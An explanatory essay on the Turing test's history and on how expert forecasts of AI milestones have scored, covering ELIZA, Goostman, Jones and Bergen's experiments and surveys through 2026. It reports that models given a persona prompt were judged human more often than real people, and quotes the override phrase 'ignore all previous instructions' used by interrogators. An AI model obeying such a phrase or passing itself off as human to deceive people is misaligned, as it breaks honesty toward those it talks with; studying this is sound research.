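A computer could meet the ranking condition after coming second, third and last, provided that two of the people did no better. Luck could also play a large part. A computer with a 30% chance of fooling any one judge, the level in Turing's forecast, would fool at least two of three judges about 22% of the time. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If one is enough, and each trial has new judges who decide independently, the computer has a 52% chance of fooling at least two judges in at least one of three trials. The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely, but three judges is still a small number to decide a question that took 27 years to settle.

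For *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 researchers at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing a third-grade pupil's schoolwork, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human ability. For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

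The respondents did not agree on the order of the milestones, except that superhuman ability would not come before the others. One thought creative science was probably easier for a machine than imitating a human mind, because a scientist doesn't need to get bored and distracted as people do, so a machine might win a Nobel Prize and still fail the Turing test. The survey did not ask about speech recognition or driving, so we don't know whether these researchers expected conversation to come before or after them. The respondents were interested enough in human-level AI to attend a conference on it, which should have made them optimistic, but the date by which they gave a machine a 50% chance of passing the Turing test now looks about fifteen years too late.

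### ELIZA, the Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, the first famous conversation program, in the mid-1960s. In its best-known version it plays a psychotherapist. ELIZA looks for a keyword in what the user types, swaps the pronouns, and fits the rest into a ready-made reply. If the user mentions an argument with a brother, it may ask for more about the family. If it finds no keyword, it asks the user to go on. The role hides the program's lack of knowledge about the world, because a therapist can keep asking questions without showing any such knowledge.

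In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began funding a yearly contest. He offered $100,000 for a program that could pass a full test and a smaller prize for each year's most humanlike entry. At the first contest, the judges had to keep to one topic for each witness. The winning program, whose topic was whimsical conversation, convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Three judges mistook a woman who was an expert on Shakespeare for a machine because they thought no person could know so much. The best-known later result came in 2008, when the program Elbot fooled 3 of 12 judges.

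Many AI researchers thought the contest worthless. Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop it. Under the rules, the contest would end once somebody won the grand prize, which would also entitle the winner to Minsky's $100, so Loebner declared Minsky a co-sponsor. The contest was last held in 2019, and nobody ever won the grand prize.

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass the Turing test. It had fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations, and the organizers had set the pass mark at 30%. In *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass*, Kastrenakes describes its persona as a 13-year-old writing in a second language. The persona, supposedly a boy from Ukraine, gave the program an excuse for strange English, for not knowing things and for changing the subject.

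Ten judges out of 30 is also weak statistical evidence. The true rate could easily have been anywhere from 19% to 51%, so Goostman may not have met even the 30% mark. Kurzweil refused to claim victory, although he had the most to gain. He posted a transcript to show how poor the conversation was, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

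### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, began with a simpler form of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 was still less convincing than real people.

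A three-party test avoids this problem because interrogators compare a machine directly with a person each time. If they mistake the machine for the person half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. In earlier three-party tests of language models, interrogators had correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two three-party experiments, one with 126 undergraduates and one with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator saw a split screen with two conversations, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, which left little room for close questioning.

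Jones and Bergen tested four systems: ELIZA, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The minimal version told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona version also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona because it did best in a trial of five sets of instructions and seven models. They then registered their predictions and tested it on new participants, so choosing the best performer did not inflate the results.

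The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human.

| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

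With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups, by far more than chance would explain. The claim that LLaMa passed is weaker because it rests on interrogators not doing significantly better than guessing, which can happen in a small experiment even when there is a real difference. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with undergraduates, which is compatible with interrogators being right as much as 64% of the time.

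Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. In that sense, the people who wrote the instructions deserve part of the credit for the pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instruction, and that a company could train a model to behave the same way without it.

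A machine can be more convincing than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a real person may not match it. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no persona to play, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be slangy, introverted 19-year-olds.

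The persona of a shy teenager who types in slang gives a reason for short answers, much as Goostman's persona of a boy writing in a foreign language gave a reason for mistakes. But GPT-4.5 was compared directly with a fluent person, often another student at the same university, and was judged to be the human in more than two-thirds of games.

#### Longer conversations and better questions

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added an experiment with 205 people and 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%.

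The extra time clearly didn't let interrogators reliably tell the models from people, though it may have helped a little. LLaMa won 65% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants, and the nine-point fall in the longer games could be chance. But even within the five-minute experiments, interrogators identified LLaMa more often in longer games. GPT-5 could have scored lower than GPT-4.5 because the conversations were longer or because the model was different.

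Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful interrogators said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common way of getting a language model to drop its role. Few people tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway.

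It is still unclear whether experts would do better. In these experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. But the tactics that worked best are ones an expert would think of early. Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts. They suggest trying conversations of an hour or more, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. All their tests were in writing. In the spoken and video tests of 2025 and 2026, machines usually did much worse, except in very short calls.

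### How predicting text produced conversation

Turing estimated that sixty people writing a conversation program by hand would need fifty years to fill a memory of a billion binary digits, if each wrote about a thousand digits a day, as he did, and they discarded nothing. He wanted a faster method and proposed building a simple machine and teaching it like a child. The Loebner Prize contestants mostly wrote their programs by hand, reply by reply.

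The models that passed learned to talk by training on a different task, predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). Suppose a woman in a story says she has failed her driving test for the third time, and a friend answers, "Oh no, I'm so". The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, perhaps 60% for "sorry" and 5% for "happy". The training program then calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the real next word. The penalty is 0.5 if that word is "sorry" and 3.0 if it is "happy". The program adjusts all the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process for trillions of words.

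The n-gram models of speech recognition also predicted words, but only from the last few. If those words are "I'm so", the prediction can't take the driving test into account. Language models use a network called a transformer, which calculates how relevant each earlier word is to the next one, even from thousands of words back. To predict a friend's reply well, the network has to use information about who is speaking, what has happened to them and how people usually respond to bad news.

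Such a network can also write. A program picks a word according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text so far is a conversation, the most likely continuation is another remark. To turn these networks into assistants, developers trained them further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings.

None of this was an attempt to pass the Turing test, and the last step probably made passing harder. An assistant is polite, knows something about everything and admits to being an AI when asked. Appearing human also requires some ignorance. Interrogators in the five-minute experiments were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Turing anticipated this in his paper, where the machine takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100. The persona instructions,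 which were a few paragraphs of English, worked partly because they undid some of the assistant's habits.

Neither party to the bet foresaw this route. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain first and the machine to read the world's literature after it had mastered basic language, but it mastered language by reading. Kapor thought questions about human experience would expose a machine, but they were among the least effective that interrogators asked, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Kapor may still be right that some knowledge never gets into text, although the interrogators didn't find any in 15 minutes.

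Turing underestimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. He wrote that he would be surprised if it needed more than a billion binary digits. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, and at 16 binary digits each they take up about 6,500 times that much.

### When did a machine pass?

| Milestone date | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2014 | Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges, with a persona that excused its mistakes |
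| Demonstration | 2024 | Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time in one-to-one conversations |
| Parity | 2025 | GPT-4.5 did better than real people in five-minute, three-party tests |
| Routine use | 2022 | With ChatGPT, anyone could hold a typed conversation with a machine |
| Routine use | By 2025 | Anyone could instruct a public model to pass as a person in a short chat |

The parity date is the firmest, although it applies only to short typed conversations with judges who are not experts. Turing's forecast required less than parity. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met it by winning more than 30% of their games even with minimal instructions, but this took about 75 years rather than the fifty he predicted. If Goostman counts, it took 64. The 30% threshold was not demanding, however. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came close by winning 27% of its games with inattentive Prolific participants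 as judges, and with only 73 games its true rate could have been above 30%.

The 1952 forecast of "at least 100 years" is harder to score. It was far too long if Turing meant an ordinary judge who may ask anything, but if he meant Newman asking the questions, no published result yet settles whether it was wrong.

The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil remains open. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 and may call for a session before then if he raises the money for it. No test so far has met the rules, which require two hours of conversation. The longest of Jones and Bergen's conversations lasted 15 minutes. The rules also let a committee on which Kapor has a voice choose judges who know what to ask. Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asks them whether a machine will pass under the rules of the bet, and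 in an undated snapshot the 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%.

### What a pass shows

The date a machine passed the Turing test does not depend on whether it was intelligent. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, asks separately whether language models have passed, whether they passed in the right way, and whether they are intelligent. A reader can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the last.

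Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, thinks the first question needs rewording, because Turing left so much unspecified that there is no single Turing test, only various tests like his. The answer also depends on the judge. Credulous judges have an ordinary conversation, notice nothing wrong and accept the machine as intelligent. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for particular failings and compare the machine with an ideally intelligent person, a standard that many people would fail too. By Rapaport's account, language models have passed with the general public but not, so far, with most incredulous judges.

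Rapaport compares the test to a television cooking contest. The winner is the cook whose dish the judges preferred that day, and there is no independent standard of good cooking to check them against. In the same way, a verdict of "intelligent" reflects the judge as well as the machine. He describes a user who talked to ELIZA while playing Hamlet. The program repeated an earlier remark at random, and the user saw the play in a new light, an insight that came entirely from the user.

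Gonçalves takes nearly the opposite view on whether the method matters. He quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests without proving anything. Turing called it "a gross form of cheating", almost like hiding a man inside, if the builders had planned the machine's behavior in advance. He said a machine that learned from experience would be much more impressive. ELIZA would prove nothing by this standard even if it fooled everybody, but language models count because they learned to talk. Gonçalves does not claim that they consciously deceive anyone. Rapaport replies in effect that a judge sees only the output. People call each other intelligent without examining each other's neurons, so it should not matter whether a machine's answers come from logic or from statistical "donkey work".

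Gonçalves uses a calculation by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber to answer the common objection that language models only repeat what they have memorized. A machine that relied on memory alone would have to store a reply to every possible conversation, and the number of possible conversations multiplies with each additional word. Even a memory as large as the known universe would hold enough replies for less than a minute of talk. The models must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up answers. But this rules out only pure memorization, and the models could still fall far short of human understanding.

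Turing thought that follow-up questions would expose a machine that had only memorized its answers. In his example, the interrogator asks why a sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine explains that "a spring day" would not scan. Language models give such explanations easily. Rapaport doubts that these explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and cites evidence that they are untrustworthy. He compares them to the stories that some split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, invent to explain their own odd behavior. Because those patients are intelligent, the comparison also suggests that a machine could invent explanations and still be intelligent.

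The experiments provide a simpler reason not to treat a pass as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with one set of instructions and 73% with another, although its weights, knowledge and ability to reason were the same. GPT-4o, which could write programs and pass examinations, scored no higher than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. They reject the idea that the models won by tricks, because they think superficial style alone cannot make a machine seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This argument is weaker for conversations of eight messages, in which style is much of what an interrogator can judge.

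Kurzweil's claim that no trick could pass a properly designed test has therefore not really been tested. He had in mind a competent judge who moves quickly from subject to subject, but most of these interrogators chatted about their day.

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus argues that the pass hardly matters and again proposes a different test, which he first suggested in 2014, in which a machine would watch a television program and answer questions about it. Nobody had fully built that test when he wrote the piece, partly because people publish analyses of popular shows within hours, and a machine could copy those. An article in Science, which the Cambridge center CHIA summarized in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), objects to using human imitation as the standard for progress in AI.

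Rapaport worries that people who accept the AI-written summary at the top of search results without checking it are treating the machine as they would a knowledgeable person, usually without noticing that they are making a judgment.

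## Forecasts since 2016 and how they scored

Most forecasters of speech recognition, driving and conversation gave a single date, which shows whether they were early or late but not how confident they were. The machine learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey also gave probabilities for 32 tasks, so their answers can be scored by a fixed rule, and the pace they expected can be checked separately from the order. Such checks are rare, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts whose dates have passed as one sign that AI forecasting is still immature.

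### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 of them replied. The survey took 12 minutes. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, because people with strong views might otherwise have been more likely to take part. Most respondents worked at universities, and the median respondent was six years into their career. Each person saw a random selection of questions, so the forecast for any one task comes from only 24 to 52 people.

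As in the 2023 survey, some respondents named dates for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and others named probabilities for fixed periods, and the wording affected their answers. Patrick Levermore, who later scored the survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, gives the example of composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The median respondent asked for a date gave it a 50% chance within 10 years, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it 27.5% over the same period. In Levermore's comparison of ten tasks, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three.

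The table shows the years until even odds for seven tasks. The middle column gives the median answers of people who named dates. The last column gives the figures Grace and colleagues published, which combine both wordings and come from averaged probability curves.

| Task | Asked for a date | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human operator | 6 | 8.2 |
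| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 7 | 9.6 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 10 | 7.8 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 8.2 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | 33.8 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 43.4 |

Telephone banking comes four years before transcription in one column and slightly after it in the other, so the survey gives no reliable order for those two. The order at the extremes is much more reliable, since laundry comes first and research mathematics last by either method, 38 to 45 years apart. The researchers gave even odds that machines could take over truck driving by 2027. They expected machines to take over household and driving work long before advanced mathematics, much as in the popular account.

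### Levermore's scoring of 32 tasks

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. Since a "feasible" task could still take a lab up to a year, he compared this count with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead, which implied about 9.

He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the task was achieved and 0 if it was not. For simplicity, he rounded forecasts of 50% or more to 50% and all others to 10%. Four of the tasks show how this works.

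| Task | Forecast | Done by February 2023? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Fold laundry | 50% | No | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| Transcribe speech | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

These four average 0.27. Over all 32 tasks the squared gaps add up to 6.80, an average of 0.21. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who picked at random from 10%, 50% and 90% would have averaged 0.36. Levermore also altered the forecasts to see whether other expectations would have scored better.

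| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Lengthening or shortening the waits made the score worse, so the researchers seem to have judged the overall pace about right. But their advantage may be smaller than it looks, because applying the same rounding to Levermore's published medians gives scores of 0.24 when the waits are multiplied by 1.5 and 0.25 when they are divided by 1.5.

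### What the shuffle shows about order

Shuffling the forecast dates among the tasks directly tests whether the researchers predicted the order, because it leaves the overall pace unchanged. If they had known nothing about which tasks would come first, their real forecasts should have done no better than the shuffled ones. Shuffling worsened the score from 0.21 to 0.31, which Levermore took as slight evidence that experts can tell which areas of AI will progress fastest.

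However, he ran only one shuffle, which scored 0.31. The method reduces every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, so one can calculate the score of every possible shuffle. The average is 0.27, and only about one in six scores as badly as his did. About one in nine does at least as well as the experts, so luck can't be ruled out as an explanation for their score.

A forecaster who correctly expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, but had no idea which nine, could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore estimates that his rounding and related shortcuts worsened the researchers' score by 5% to 10%, so a finer method might have put them at about 0.20. Even then, what they knew about the order would have improved their score only a little.

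More than two-thirds of their total penalty came from six tasks that they gave only a 10% chance and that Levermore judged done. Five of the six involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of factual question. The sixth was producing a video of a scene from a new angle. Three computer game tasks and laundry, each given a 50% chance, had not been done. Levermore concluded that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

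#### How firm the judgments are

Levermore's own 90% range for the number of completed tasks was 7 to 15. He changed two of his verdicts after readers objected, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. He had counted the game StarCraft 2 as done, but a reader showed that the program AlphaStar had beaten one of the best players only when that player was under heavy restrictions. He changed his verdict on explaining a game's moves from not done to done, partly because ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves well, and partly because it gave a clear account of another program's play in an imaginary game. The second account is poor evidence, since the task was to explain a machine's actual moves.

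The word "feasible" also makes scoring difficult, because a task can be feasible before anyone has done it. Respondents gave a 90% chance that a machine could beat the best people at the game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore marked this as not done, but thinks that is mainly because no lab seriously tried. He guessed that if top labs had attempted four of the unfinished tasks a year earlier, including Angry Birds and laundry, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two. Counting only public achievements therefore makes the experts look too optimistic about tasks that labs did not seriously attempt.

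### Eight tasks in late 2026

The ten-year median forecasts reached their predicted dates in mid-2026, or will reach them in mid-2027 if Levermore's extra year is added. This table lists the seven tasks above, with the dates from people who named dates, and adds truck driving.

| Task | Even odds by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Late 2021 | Missed its date, and open since 2023 |
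| Telephone banking | Mid-2022 | Missed its date, and open since 2023 |
| High school essay | Mid-2023 | Done in early 2023 |
| Transcribe speech | Mid-2026 | Done in noise, less clearly with accents |
| Write Python | Mid-2026 | Done by 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Putnam contest | 2051 | Almost certainly within reach |
| Prove top theorems | 2066 | Proofs done, but people still chose the problems |

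The essay forecast was close. Levermore marked the task as not done in February 2023 because the known ChatGPT essays had earned poor or middling grades. Soon afterward he agreed with a reader that essays from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot met the standard, about four months before the median date.

The Python milestone was also reached early. Levermore accepted that OpenAI's Codex could already write simple algorithms, although one colleague objected that Codex had seen many such programs in training. That objection no longer matters, because AI can now do much harder work than writing a short sorting program. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by April 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three hours, on a measure by the evaluator METR that consists largely of software work.

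For transcription, Levermore relied on OpenAI's statement that Whisper was close to professional accuracy, which is a higher standard than the survey's "typical human". But one reader tried Whisper on accented speech in a noisy place and thought it did worse than a person would. Machines have since beaten ordinary listeners on noisy recordings, but accents still cause errors, so the forecast of 2026 was reasonable for the task as worded.

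Telephone banking was not achieved by its forecast date, and it is hard to say when it will be or whether it already has been. The survey's standard was that the machine should do the job as well as a human operator without annoying customers more. This does not require customers to mistake the machine for a person, so the voice tests in which people quickly noticed a machine do not show whether the standard has been met. That would take a comparison of customers' experience with machines and human operators, including the many unusual requests that a bank receives.

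Truck driving still has until 2027, but truckers spend much of their time on freeways, where Waymo has suspended its driverless service.

The Putnam forecast was wrong by about 25 years. The contest's problems have known answers, and AI can now solve much harder problems. By September 2026, according to Todd, AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark whose typical problem might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

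For research mathematics, the evidence is stronger but the task is more demanding. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt. That is routine, and the proofs needed little human help. But the survey task, as AI Impacts worded it, includes "generating the theorems to prove", and OpenAI set its system to work on the most famous open problems, which people had posed long before. On a strict reading of that clause, the milestone can still be considered unmet.

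### Did mathematics overtake laundry?

Respondents who named dates expected AI to prove top theorems 44.5 years after it could fold laundry. If the results of autumn 2026 count, AI reached the theorem milestone about 40 years early. In that case, it reached theorems before laundry only if the laundry milestone came after autumn 2026, more than about five years later than forecast.

Laundry folding was at least a year late, since Levermore found in February 2023 that no robot met the standard. The task requires the median store employee's speed as well as quality, so a timed comparison with employees would be needed to settle whether a robot has met it since. A video of a robot neatly folding shirts is not enough. Machines may therefore have proved top theorems before they could fold laundry to this standard, but that has not been established.

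Even if laundry came first, the forecast gap between it and mathematics has almost vanished. A robot that met the laundry standard the day after Levermore published his scores would have preceded the mathematics of autumn 2026 by less than four years, when the researchers had expected more than forty. His guess about what labs could have done if they had tried makes the gap somewhat less certain, because laundry may have been feasible before anyone demonstrated it. The case that mathematics came first is stronger for truck driving, which the researchers expected almost four decades before top theorems. There is still no clear evidence of machines doing the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

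### The surveys of 2022 to 2024

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and the results cast doubt on the first survey's good score. A reader of Levermore's post, whose own similar analysis had also found the 2016 respondents well calibrated, called the new version "total garbage". Respondents still placed several tasks about five years ahead, including some that ChatGPT could do a few months later and at least one that machines had clearly done before the survey began. The reader concluded that the earlier group had probably been lucky. A sudden turn to unpredictable progress in late 2022 did not explain the errors either, since ChatGPT was part of what the earlier group had got right.

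Levermore found the new data hard to analyze and thought some of the answers were reasonable. The median forecast had fallen from 10 years to about 5 for a hit song, and from 10 years to about 3 for answering open-ended questions. But he agreed that researchers still gave future dates for many tasks he had judged already done, and that they seemed poorly informed about recent work across their field.

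Another explanation is that respondents applied a stricter standard than Levermore did. Speech researchers may have done the same in 2021 when they forecast accurate transcription for 2030. Someone who knows how a system fails may hesitate to call a task finished. But a stricter standard would not excuse every error, because the survey described many of the tasks in detail.

The dates for AI in general barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved suddenly. In 2016, the combined date at which machines had even odds of outperforming people at every task was 2061, and in 2022 it was 2060. In the 2023 survey it moved to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation came forward by 48 years, according to Sarma and colleagues. ChatGPT had come out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many researchers apparently revised their views only after using or hearing about it.

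Researchers did not revise their forecasts enough for mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at top conferences answered another edition of the survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054.

### Forecasts of mathematics, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley ran a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on several AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. They expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. The forecast looked less than a year ahead and was too low by a factor of about four, even though the test was precisely defined and its results were not in dispute.

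The Millennium Prize Problems are far harder. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by certain dates. The panel's own report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes 339 members from industry, universities and policy organizations, of whom 277 answered this set of questions between August 18 and September 15.

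The median answer was 60% by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The disagreement had little to do with profession. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on many questions and found significant differences in 7.8% of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

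The first result came a year after the panel answered. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the motion can break down in finite time and includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An unreleased model had worked on the problem for about 88 hours, with up to 10,000 copies running at once.

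The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 the company set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and quotes its researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The people who started the run were wrong about the following week, even though they knew more about the model than any outside forecaster could.

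On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The next day, volunteers certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written.

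| Forecaster | Made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 |
| Median of the expert panel | August–September 2025 | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 |
| Most confident quarter of the panel | August–September 2025 | At least 81% by 2040 |
| Least confident quarter of the panel | August–September 2025 | 30% or less by 2040 |

The median expert's squared error on the 2040 question is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. The most confident quarter of experts have errors of at most 0.04, and the least confident quarter have errors of at least 0.49. On the 2030 question, a forecast of 20% gives an error of 0.64. The median expert was right that AI would probably do it but badly wrong about how soon. One event cannot show who forecasts well in general, because some of the most confident quarter may be confident about everything.

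The wording of the question mattered too. The panel's question counts proofs made with substantial help from AI, so both proofs satisfy it. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. An undated snapshot shows a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because Alpöge guided Claude through months of work. The Navier–Stokes proof might qualify once a journal publishes it. The Metaculus median could turn out to be about eight years too late rather than nearly thirty, depending partly on how soon that happens.

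The panel also made a forecast about driving, which cannot be scored yet. The median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Members of the public expected 12%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, expected 8%. When superforecasters and experts differed on the panel's questions, the superforecasters usually expected less progress, and in mathematics they expected too little. They may do better on driving, because remote staff, recalls and permits can slow the growth of a service whose cars already work.

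### Revised dates and admitted errors

Todd compared forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months, though the rule would not have worked for Elon Musk's promises about self-driving.

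Todd's comparison covers mostly benchmarks, software work and company revenue. It includes no physical tasks such as laundry or truck driving, so it shows only that people underestimated progress in the areas where AI was moving fastest. The forecasts did better on broader effects. Most forecasters expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

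Todd's record is mixed. In 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. He had thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas.

He blames two other mistakes for many of his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, three more doublings bring it to 32%, but someone who expects it to keep gaining two percentage points at a time would forecast only 10%. A similar mistake could account for part of the miss on MATH, though a score can't keep doubling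 as it approaches 100%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, was one of the more accurate forecasts. Events moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, but the project still made its forecast dates much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. All the contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. Before the revision, the contributor who expected this soonest gave a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform leading experts at almost everything before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

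The revision relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already accelerating research at a single lab. If that estimate is too high, or if faster research brings smaller gains than expected, the dates could move back again. The forecasts also concern AI in general, and Levermore's scores showed that a group can be right about the average pace and still misjudge which tasks come first. That difficulty also affects a forecast for "virtually everything", which includes the tasks that come last.

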